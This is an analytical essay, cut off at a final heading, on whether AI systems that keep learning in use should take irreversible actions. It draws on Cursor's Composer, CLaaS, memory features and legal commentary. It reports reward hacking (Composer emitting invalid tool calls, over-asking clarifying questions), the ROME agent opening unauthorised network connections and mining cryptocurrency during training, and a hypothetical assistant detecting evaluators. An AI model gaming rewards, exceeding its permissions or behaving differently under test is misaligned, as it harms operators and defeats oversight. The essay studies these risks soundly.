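# Should AI systems that are still learning be permitted to take irreversible actions?

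## What counts as still learning, and what counts as irreversible

Developers finish training most AI systems before testing and deploying them. Some systems keep learning after deployment, from the tasks they carry out and from the people who correct them. Whether these systems should be allowed to take irreversible actions depends a good deal on what "learning" and "irreversible" mean.

Suppose an office agent, a language model with access to a company's files, mail and databases and permission to act on them, has spent six months sorting customer records. Whenever staff corrected it, it wrote down a rule (closed accounts go to the archive, anything marked "dispute" stays where it is) and consulted that rule the next time. Now a manager asks it to permanently delete every record more than seven years old. The agent has learned a great deal about these records since its first day, and nobody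 has tested it in that time. If it drew a wrong rule from one of those corrections, the company may not find out until somebody needs a deleted record.

The case is invented, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, built a very similar agent for simulated bank customers. After each failed conversation, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote one when-then rule into an external store that it could search later. Its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same model without the store. Part of that gain came from looking up corrections to the same task, since the agent had four tries at each of 97 tasks. The authors also work for the company that makes the store. Still, the agent's behaviour changed even though the model itself did not.

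### Training, freezing and testing

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights determine how the model responds to an input. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with what the trainers wanted and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Engineers can test a checkpoint, put it to use, or go back to it if later training causes a problem.

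The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build a model. They first train it for weeks or months on an enormous body of text, images or sound, then alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specification. Finally, they connect it to filters, tools and other software and release it. The released model is in effect a checkpoint, whose weights stay fixed until the developers replace it. Even if a vendor often uses complaints to train, test and release a new version, each version is frozen and does not learn while in use.

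The advantage of this cycle is that the system in use is the same one that was tested. This advantage is smaller if the tests are poor, and the *Report* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the world. Once a system learns in use, it may no longer be the system that was tested.

### Where the learning goes

A model's weights can keep changing after release. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that stores a working agent's interactions and trains the agent on them in the background. The service reuses old interactions because new ones are scarce. An agent in the real world gets only one try at each situation, since nobody can easily reset the world. Training is called online reinforcement learning when the reward comes from actions the system is taking now, in the setting where it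 acts.

The office agent learns by another route. Its weights stay fixed while the notes it reads keep changing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, puts both routes into one formula. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them (memories, skills, notes) and e for new experience. Learning is then a rule U that turns the old pair into a new one:

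(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

If the weights θ are frozen, all the learning happens in the step from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. This kind of learning can still change a system's performance substantially, sometimes more than updating the weights does. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly small model on streams of related tasks, such as repairing one code library or querying one database. The model carried experience forward as text, as weight updates, or as both. Replaying past attempts as text raised average success from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent, a larger gain than either method of updating the weights achieved alone. The order might be different with a bigger model or a longer stream of tasks.

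Stored lessons can also end up where they do not belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a program-repair rule from one family of bugs, which a shared memory later adds to its instructions for quite different bugs. In the office, a sound rule about closed accounts could end up in the instructions for suspended accounts in the same way.

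A system is still learning if its own experience is changing its later behaviour, through its weights or its stored memory. "Frozen" by itself means only that the weights stay fixed while the system is in use, so a frozen system can still learn through its memory. In a fully frozen system, the memory, instructions and tools stay fixed too.

AI systems can also change within a single conversation. If you tell a chatbot that your firm writes dates with the day first, it will do so for the rest of that conversation, but not in a new one unless the product has saved the instruction. This kind of adaptation mostly falls outside the definition, because every new conversation starts from the state that the developers tested, and their tests can include how the model adapts as it goes. It is still a borderline case, because an agent may work for days in one unbroken session and gather as much information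 as a memory file would hold. If it then deletes records, forgetting what it learned when the session ends will not restore them.

Newer techniques make this distinction even harder to draw. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers methods that change a model's weights, or some other writable state, while it is handling a request. Only some of these changes last. Whether a change lasts is therefore a better test than where it is stored. The term in-deployment adaptation covers any lasting change in behaviour that a system acquires in use, however it arises.

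### Degrees of irreversibility

"Irreversible" is no easier to define than "learning". The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spent July in Greece cannot go back and spend it elsewhere. A ban on irreversible acts in that sense would prohibit everything. Scientists who rely on the word often leave it vague. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 articles that made substantive use of the idea and found that only a quarter defined it. The paper distinguishes relative irreversibility, where a change might reverse but too slowly to matter to the people concerned, from categorical irreversibility, where no reversal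 is possible, as with the extinction of a species.

Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, so one should ask how much it would cost to reverse an effect. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper in automated planning, makes this idea exact. It counts an action as reversible within a budget k if some way of undoing its outcomes costs at most k. The cost can be measured optimistically, by the cheapest recovery that could succeed, or pessimistically, by the worst course the recovery could take. Suppose that restoring the office's records takes an hour if last night's backup ran, and three weeks of retyping from paper if it failed. The deletion is then reversible within an hour on the optimistic measure and within three weeks on the pessimistic one. The pessimistic measure is the better one to use when deciding whether a machine may act alone.

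An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects soon enough to help and without unacceptable expense or other loss. One also has to ask to whom the loss is acceptable, because a loss that the system's owner accepts may fall on somebody else.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) apply a scale of this sort to the actions of software agents. Its five classes are, in order, no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or person acting must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

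A sent message fails the last condition. The sender can delete the stored copy, but the recipients have read it, and Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible for this reason. The message may still do no harm. Irreversibility makes a serious harm worse, but it doesn't make a trivial harm serious. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, whose loss is permanent but calls for no special precautions.

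A deleted database can be restored if there is a backup, but the restoration can do damage of its own. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file wiped out the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. In another experiment, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had added since, and left the database looking exactly as it had at the start. These were small staged trials, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often such losses occur. They do show that having a backup isn't enough to make an action reversible. The backup may also be temporary. If a firm overwrites its backups every month, a deletion can become permanent within weeks. The harm may also fall on someone outside the firm, which may manage perfectly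 well without its old files when a former employee needs one of them to prove a pension entitlement.

The body may clear a drug within a day but keep its effects for years, so clearance time is a misleading measure of whether a dose is reversible. *Irreversibility and Medical Treatment*, a Healthcare Economist blog post, reports a more suitable definition from a 2010 paper by Zivin and Neidell, in which a treatment is irreversible when it changes how well later treatments will work. A course of antibiotics that leaves behind resistant bacteria is irreversible in this sense even if the patient feels fine, and the patient bears the loss no matter who owns the dosing system.

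A lethal strike is at the far end of the scale because no amount of money or time can reverse it. A government can compensate the family, but not the person who was killed.

Many small reversible acts can also add up to something irreversible. If the office agent moves one record to the wrong folder, a clerk can move it back in seconds. If it misfiles a few dozen a day for a year, among thousands that it files correctly, each move is still reversible, but the archive may be impossible to repair because nobody knows which moves to reverse. A safeguard that checks one action at a time could pass every move. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that build up over many uses, sometimes over several sessions, with no single event for an investigator to examine. Greenhouse gases build up similarly, and Sunstein notes that even a falling rate of emissions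 still adds to the concentration in the air. A system that is still learning may also learn its next rule from the records it misfiled.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Sunstein stresses that every option in a decision may involve irreversible losses, and that a precaution against one loss can cause another. If the agent leaves the old records alone and thieves copy them the following week, deleting the records later will not undo the theft. A patient with a fast-moving infection can die while a cautious system waits for more data. The decision therefore has to weigh the harms of acting against the harms of not acting.

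### Two worries that are easily confused

People who object to giving a learner the power to delete records may be worried about its ignorance or about drift. An ignorant agent has never met a record that a court has ordered the firm to keep, and will treat it like any other. Drift is the difference between how the system behaves now and how it behaved when it was tested. "Still learning" means ignorance when it appears on a trainee's badge, but a safety engineer who writes it in a report is more likely to mean drift.

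Ignorance and drift can occur separately. On its first day, the office agent is exactly the system its developers tested, but it has no information about this office. Six months later, it may have more information about the records than most of the staff do, but no test has covered its current state. Freezing the agent on the first day, memory included, prevents drift but makes its ignorance permanent. In the experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the model without a memory failed 84 of the 97 bank tasks on all four tries, and it had no way to use those failures to do better on a fifth. More experience reduces ignorance but allows more drift.

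An agent can become more capable and less careful in the same run. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed to replay their past attempts solved far more tasks, but often skipped inspecting and verifying the task in front of them. Adding reinforcement learning restored some of the checking. Skipping these checks is especially dangerous when an agent is about to delete files permanently, and testing the original model would not have revealed the habit.

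Engineers can correct drift by reloading an old checkpoint or wiping the memory, which wouldn't correct ignorance. But this restores only the system, not what it has changed outside itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical treatment of agents that must change course mid-task, states formally that if an action can be neither undone nor compensated for, its effect remains whatever the agent does next. Reloading the checkpoint therefore wouldn't recover the office's lost records.

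There are four main positions on whether systems that are still learning should be allowed to take irreversible actions. The strictest would require developers to freeze a system and test the frozen version before it takes any such action. A more permissive position would let the system keep learning, provided that each change stays within limits approved in advance. A third would trust the system to act while learning if its designers have built it to hold back or ask for help when it is unsure. The fourth would base the approval requirement on the action rather than on whether the system is still learning, so a permanent deletion would need the same approval whether the agent learned something this morning or has not changed in a year.

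## How AI systems learn while in use today

### Release cycles at the large laboratories

The AI systems that most people use still learn and act at different times, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors release each model with its weights frozen. According to Tablan and colleagues, updating the weights more often requires training equipment, risks catastrophic forgetting (a network losing old skills while it acquires new ones), and means repeating the evaluation and safety checks after every update. Many organisations lack the resources for this, so their agents don't become more capable while in service.

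Releases have nonetheless come closer together. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) listed five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released within weeks of each other, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which came seven days after GPT-6 Sol. A short interval doesn't show that the later model learned from people's use of the earlier one, since a company can develop several versions at the same time. Some products also switch between models. For example, Anthropic routes cybersecurity requests from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. Users may therefore notice a change in behaviour between weeks, or even between requests, although no model has learned anything in that time.

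Elon Musk's company xAI may have gone further. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on the blog of the retailer BASENOR, repeats xAI's claim that it updates its Grok 4.20 model every week based on real-world use. A retailer's post is weak evidence of how xAI trains its models, and even if the claim is true, weekly updates could come from an ordinary cycle of training, testing and release.

People at Anthropic have expected continual learning to arrive soon, though not all of them think it matters much. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as seeing some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted somebody would solve it satisfactorily in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models' lack of the human ability to learn on the fly was a real puzzle, but guessed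 that it probably didn't matter. That spring and summer, Anthropic and OpenAI added a simpler kind of learning to their products, through memory.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut the time between learning and acting to a few hours. Its coding model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains the model on its customers' reactions using reinforcement learning (RL), a method it had already used on an earlier model, Tab.

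Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, where a program can run the model's code and score the result. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, and a model trained on a poor imitation of a programmer may do badly with a real one. Training on real sessions removes that mismatch. It also avoids a second weakness of simulations. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell its environment is fake, and then tries tricks that would earn a better reward there. This is also a problem for tests of a frozen model, which are usually simulations too.

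Each cycle of real-time RL begins with the checkpoint that customers are using. Software in the editor records how they respond to the model's work, and Cursor distils billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from these sessions into rewards. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether it has become significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one, and the next round of data comes from the people using it. The process takes about five hours.

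The speed matters because rewards guide training better when they come from the same model that is being trained. If Cursor trained today's Composer on reactions to last month's version, the training would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method by running A/B tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. The first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Those two measures are also close to what the training rewards, and a programmer may keep a flawed edit because nobody has noticed the flaw yet.

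Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a tool call in the correct form. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so a failed attempt at a hard task could bring a negative reward but an invalid call could not. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it would probably have failed, likely because training made valid attempts at those tasks less frequent and did nothing to discourage invalid calls. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as failures.

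In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never stopped being worthwhile. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if staff had not spotted the trend and changed the reward. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a learning system will ask before it does something permanent, because a question from Composer could mean that the request was unclear or only that training had favored asking over editing.

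Jackson and colleagues accept that the risk of reward hacking is greater when a model learns from a live product, because the model can learn to exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. They also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with there. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but customers who need working code will complain, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This argument depends on the reward matching what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it did not. Reward hacking also occurs outside live learning. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a working program, with the program's own tests as the reward.

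Customers can only complain about faults they have noticed. Most currently respond within an hour of an edit, so the reward reflects roughly the first hour after the edit. If Composer deleted a file that nobody needed until months later, the loss would be discovered too late to affect the reward for the checkpoint that caused it, and Cursor might have replaced that checkpoint hundreds of times by then. Mistakes in code are fairly easy to undo, since programmers generally keep old versions of their files. The same training method would also miss delayed harm from an agent that handles payments or customer records, and there would be fewer ways to recover from it.

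Each Composer checkpoint has passed Cursor's tests and stays fixed while it serves customers, although the product as a whole is still learning. Cursor would therefore already satisfy a rule that merely required developers to freeze and test a model before letting it act, and at full speed it would do so nearly five times a day. How much safety such a rule would add depends on what tests can find in the time available. Suppose an update causes a model to delete the wrong directory once in every 10,000 tasks. A suite of 1,000 tasks would miss the error about nine times out of ten, and a busy product would get through 10,000 tasks very quickly.

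Cursor plans to extend the method to longer tasks, where an agent works in the background for hours and the user judges the finished result. Feedback on these tasks will be less frequent but clearer. Cursor also plans to adapt Composer to particular organisations whose code differs from everyone else's.

### Learning from one stream of experience

A model that adapts to one firm has far less data than a model that learns from all of Cursor's customers. The CLaaS system of Fallah and colleagues addresses this shortage. Developers can connect any agent that reaches its model through a standard chat interface by changing one line of code. The service leaves the original model unchanged and trains an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that modifies the model's output. Once its store of past conversations holds 32 examples, the service begins training the adapter on random batches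 from the store and loads the updated adapter into the running system.

Acting and training happen at the same time, on separate processors. In the experiments, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation took 30 to 60 seconds, so the weights could change during a conversation. The published procedure has no equivalent of the tests Cursor runs on an update before using it.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system on a task in which the model had to follow several complicated rules, such as never revealing a code word, while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker had three attempts in each scenario and learned from its failures. A short program checked every reply against the rules and gave a reward of one or zero. The defending model, Qwen3-8B, is small by current standards and was tested on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Without learning, it followed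 the rules in 54.3 per cent of scenarios when the attacker had one attempt, but in only 27.2 per cent when the attacker had three.

The experiment compared three algorithms that update the model's weights against a version of the model that kept its weights fixed and received the feedback from earlier scenarios as text. The figures are averages over nine runs. "Forgetting" is the average fall, in percentage points, from the best score on a group of scenarios to the score at the end of training.

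| Method | Success on later, unseen groups (%) | Final success on all groups (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Earlier feedback as text | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model also sees the checker's comments, and training moves the model towards the answers that copy would give. The model's final score of 75.2 per cent includes scenarios on which it had trained. Its score of 61.2 per cent on unseen groups is the better estimate of how it would perform next, and is still more than twice that of the model that learned nothing.

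These results seem to contradict Mirtaheri and colleagues, who got larger gains from text than from weight updates. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent that repeatedly repairs the same code library can reuse old solutions. A defender has to keep every rule in combinations it hasn't met before, while an attacker needs to break only one, so a list of earlier attacks helps the defender little. A developer can't assume that either form of learning will always be stronger, and a rule that restricted only weight updates would sometimes leave the stronger form unrestricted.

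In this experiment the model learned to obey its operator's instructions under pressure, so learning in use can make a system safer, but it can also break the system. Reusing old conversations improved REINFORCE++ up to a point. The final success rate rose from 31.2 per cent when each conversation stayed in the store for one update to 43.9 per cent at 25 updates. At 50 updates the training collapsed, although self-distillation got its best result with the same setting. Setting the learning rate too high also made the model collapse within the first one or two groups of scenarios. Fallah and colleagues found workable settings by trial and error on tasks they could repeat. A firm running such a service on its own customers would have to find them during live work, or borrow settings from a different task without knowing whether they would work.

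CLaaS is a prototype, and in its task a program could immediately and correctly check whether each reply was acceptable. Few workplaces allow such a check. For example, no comparable program can determine whether an old customer record is safe to delete.

### Agents that write their own memory

Learning through memory is already very widely used. It needs no training run, so a new behaviour can begin as soon as the system saves a note.

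OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes how memory developed in ChatGPT, where it now has to serve hundreds of millions of people over several years. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save a fact during a conversation, generally when the user told it to remember something. These notes went out of date, and ChatGPT kept nothing else. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past conversations and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version also revises them. After the trip, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the default model can also use the user's uploaded files and, if connected, their Gmail account.

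OpenAI assesses ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A system could do well on all three and still pick up a careless habit. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, or start temporary chats that neither use nor update the memory. But according to an OpenAI help page, the summary may not include every detail or source the memory can draw on, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something again makes references to it less frequent without deleting the original. The summary alone is therefore not enough to check what the system has learned before trusting it with a serious task.

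In a chatbot, a bad memory usually leads to a bad answer, which the user can ignore, but agents act on what they remember. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes memory for a service on which companies build and run agents. The agents store their lessons as ordinary files, and several agents can share a store. The company can let them read a store without writing to it, which would stop one agent's mistake from spreading to the others. A log records which agent and which session produced each memory, and developers can restore an earlier version. If the office agent had drawn a wrong rule from a correction, its owners could trace it to the day it appeared and remove it.

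A month later Anthropic added its own form of dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes or methods that several agents have found separately. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that it can read up to 100 sessions and that it builds a new memory while leaving the original intact. The old memory then serves much like a checkpoint. A careful developer could run the agent on test cases with each version before deciding which to use, but this is optional. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can either review the changes first or let the process update the memory automatically.

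Companies have a strong incentive to use these features. The Japanese firm Rakuten reported 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors from agents with memory, at 27 per cent lower cost. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming turned on. Both reports come from customers Anthropic chose to feature, and neither describes the tasks. Harvey's agents must also have completed less than about 17 per cent of the tasks without dreaming, since a higher rate could not rise sixfold. Still, even much smaller gains would persuade most firms to leave memory switched on.

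Letting a system learn through memory takes little work, partly because developers can skip the safety checks they would run after changing its weights. Developers who skip these checks treat the system as already tested because its weights are the same, but saved experience alone could produce the careless habit that Mirtaheri and colleagues observed.

### Training that reaches real systems

An agent can also do harm before its release. Training an agent with reinforcement learning requires it to use tools and run code many thousands of times. That code runs on real computers, usually inside a sandbox meant to contain its effects. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a sandbox failure during the training of an agent called ROME.

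The team learned of the problem when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's records with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself.

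In the most serious instance, the agent ROME opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. It also diverted processors the team had provided for training to mining cryptocurrency. The tasks neither requested nor required these actions. The logs are good evidence that the agent took them, but weaker evidence of why. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. That may be right, but the account of the incident gives no frequencies and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

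The team responded partly with more training. It built tasks containing hidden temptations, such as a coding job that the agent could finish faster by altering protected system files, and wrote example solutions that avoided them. It wanted, among other things, to stop the agent from carrying out irreversible operations without explicit authorisation. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model.

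The paper mentions higher costs and legal exposure but doesn't mention lost data. Still, the processor time could not be recovered, and an outside connection into a company's network could have leaked information that nobody could get back. A rule that applied only from release onward would not have covered any of this, because ROME was still in training and had no customers. The first warning came from a firewall rather than the training curves. A firewall blocks or reports traffic the same way whether a person, a finished program or a half-trained model sent it.

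## The case for freezing a system before it acts

The strictest position is that a system's owners must freeze and test it before it takes any irreversible action. The office agent could keep learning to sort records, but it couldn't permanently delete one until its owners had stopped its learning and tested it.

When an AI agent misfiles a record, the firm using it can learn from the mistake and still put the record back, but what it learns from a wrong deletion comes too late to save that record. The firm therefore needs good grounds for trusting the agent before letting it delete anything. Those grounds are mostly test results and past performance, which apply less the more the agent has changed since.

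### Test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

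Six months later those findings could be wrong, even though nobody has attacked the system. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it has become better at exploiting them. Other users, often with a real need, have objected to its refusals and were happier when it complied. A model that learns from user satisfaction would come to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, in which case even new tests would be misleading.

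CodeBot illustrates how test results could expire, but the essay contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly they do. The essay describes the evaluation of a learning system as having a "half-life", which is if anything optimistic. A half-life implies a known rate of decay, but a learning system could behave the same way through a thousand updates and change on the next.

Developers could retest the system as it learns. But in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, the researcher Chan argues that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually. A model that repeatedly takes the same tests may also adapt to them, especially if it learns from the tests themselves. Developers can avoid this adaptation by testing a copy of the system with learning turned off. By the time the tests finish, however, the original will have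 changed and the copy will not, so the copy is the better choice if only one of them is allowed to delete records.

New memories can also make an agent's old test results unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from continual learning because a developer can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. That is a good reason to prefer memory when something needs repair, but the earlier tests still didn't cover the new memories.

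*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why such an agent is also hard to test in advance. Developers can already put a model through thousands of artificial scenarios, and they could give it an artificial memory of realistic size, but imitating months of cause and effect is much harder. Suppose a correction in March led the office agent to file some records differently, staff got used to the new arrangement in April, and the agent then concluded from their behaviour that the old folders were obsolete. A tester inventing a memory before release would be unlikely to think of that sequence. Once the agent's memory stops changing, its owners can test the agent with its real memory.

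### Safety training no longer comes last

The last stage of a model's training usually teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The weights don't change after that, so safety training is the last thing to shape them. The LessWrong post calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that a system loses it if it keeps learning in use, because its most recent training then comes from its job.

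Those lessons may also change the system's behavior in unwanted ways. The post compares this to what happens to people at work, where those rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulating others. If the office agent's reward rose whenever storage costs fell, it could learn to treat doubtful records as disposable. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, with no barrier between them. Chan cites research on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, showing that even harmless, commonly used data could weaken a model's safety training. A developer who fine-tunes a model can at least examine the data beforehand and test the result before anyone uses it, whereas a system that learns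 from its users trains on whatever they type.

Continued learning also weakens some safeguards applied before deployment. Developers can keep dangerous information out of a model's original training data, but a system that goes on learning may pick it up later. Filtering new experience would help, but the LessWrong post points out that a malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

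The post also raises a more speculative possibility, that agents will change their goals by thinking about them. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will face cases where it can't be both, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. If it has a lasting memory, it can save that conclusion, and other agents that share the memory can adopt it. According to the post, several researchers disagree about what would trigger these changes in goals. The case for freezing doesn't depend on this possibility, because the fine-tuning result involves no reflection.

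Developers could repeat safety training so that it comes last again. The LessWrong post suggests a small amount of "character training", meant to reinforce the model's intended dispositions, each day before the updated model returns to service. Chan considers full training of this kind far too expensive to repeat, so the proposal depends on a small amount being enough. If the model then stayed fixed until the next day, as Cursor's checkpoints do between updates, this would be freezing on a daily cycle.

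Companies may adopt something like this without a rule. According to the post, they are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents whose learning is both unlimited and unreadable, and it is plausible that they would keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots. That would give customers some protection, but a freezing rule that applied only to released products would not cover the systems that change most, and would not have covered ROME.

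### A record of good behaviour

Staff who have worked with the office agent for months know roughly when to check its work. An update can make that knowledge wrong without anyone noticing. This matters most for serious errors that seldom occur, because it takes a long record to show that they are rare. If a system completes n independent tasks without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that an agent wrongly deletes records less than once in 10,000 deletions, a firm would need about 30,000 deletions without a mistake, all by the same version.

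An agent that updates itself after every 1,000 deletions will never build up such a record. The firm could combine the results of successive versions, but only by assuming that the updates don't raise the error rate, which is what it wanted to find out. The updates may well be improving the agent, but the firm can't show this from the record.

A dated name such as GPT-4-0613 identifies the model that a test or complaint refers to. When a model keeps learning, it may be unclear what counts as a version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether such a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

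### Reconstructing a failure

When a frozen system deletes the wrong record, engineers can load the same checkpoint and rerun the same input to see whether the mistake recurs. They can then change one part of the input at a time until they find the cause, and test a correction on the system that failed. This may be impossible if the system has changed since the mistake. A service such as CLaaS could replace the weights behind a mistake before the conversation ended. Investigators would also have to work out whether the fault came from the original training, later learning, or both.

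Saved checkpoints and logs would solve most of this problem. A system could save its weights and memory immediately before each irreversible action, and in most jobs such actions would be a small fraction of what it does. Engineers could then replay the decision much as they would with a frozen system. They would also need a log of what the system had learned from to find out how it came to be in that state. Investigators don't need every version, which could be expensive to save. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and saving it every ten seconds would produce about 1.7 million gigabytes a day. CLaaS would need less storage because it trains only a comparatively small adapter.

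The difficulty of replay is therefore a reason to require saved versions, but a weak reason to require freezing. A better reason to require freezing is that a correction to one copy of a frozen agent works in every other copy. If a thousand firms use the agent, a fault that one firm discovers is present in all the copies, and the developer can correct it once. But if each firm's agent has learned separately, the developer must examine a thousand different systems, and a correction that works in one may fail in another.

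### Responsibility for a changed system

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare article by the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), describes a dispute over an insurance tool. One company develops a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool and, over time, unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients.

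Each of the three has a defence. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to understand or prevent it. The developer understands such risks far better, but its model did not discriminate when the developer supplied it. The software company adapted a general tool to an industry with its own risks, but the tool may have worked properly when the agent bought it.

At present the AI laboratories that know most about advanced models also control what those models can do, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that letting models learn after release would move some of that control to people who know much less. It would also weaken laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them, as parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do, because a model could gain dangerous abilities after training. An audit before release would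 miss these later abilities too. A model that could not help anyone build a biological weapon when auditors examined it might gradually learn to do so while in use at a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

Uncertainty about who is liable is worse when a harm is irreversible, because compensation is then the only remedy. Three parties who blame one another can delay that compensation for years.

However, freezing would solve only part of this problem. The software company could have introduced the bias itself when it retrained the model, and freezing the tool afterwards would not have prevented a dispute with the developer. Legislators could also decide in advance that whoever deploys a learning system is responsible for what it learns. Wilf-Townsend does not think effective regulation is impossible, and expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, with some loss of privacy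 for users. A freezing rule has the more modest advantage that somebody must approve a particular version before it acts, and a court can find out who did.

### Aviation's rule

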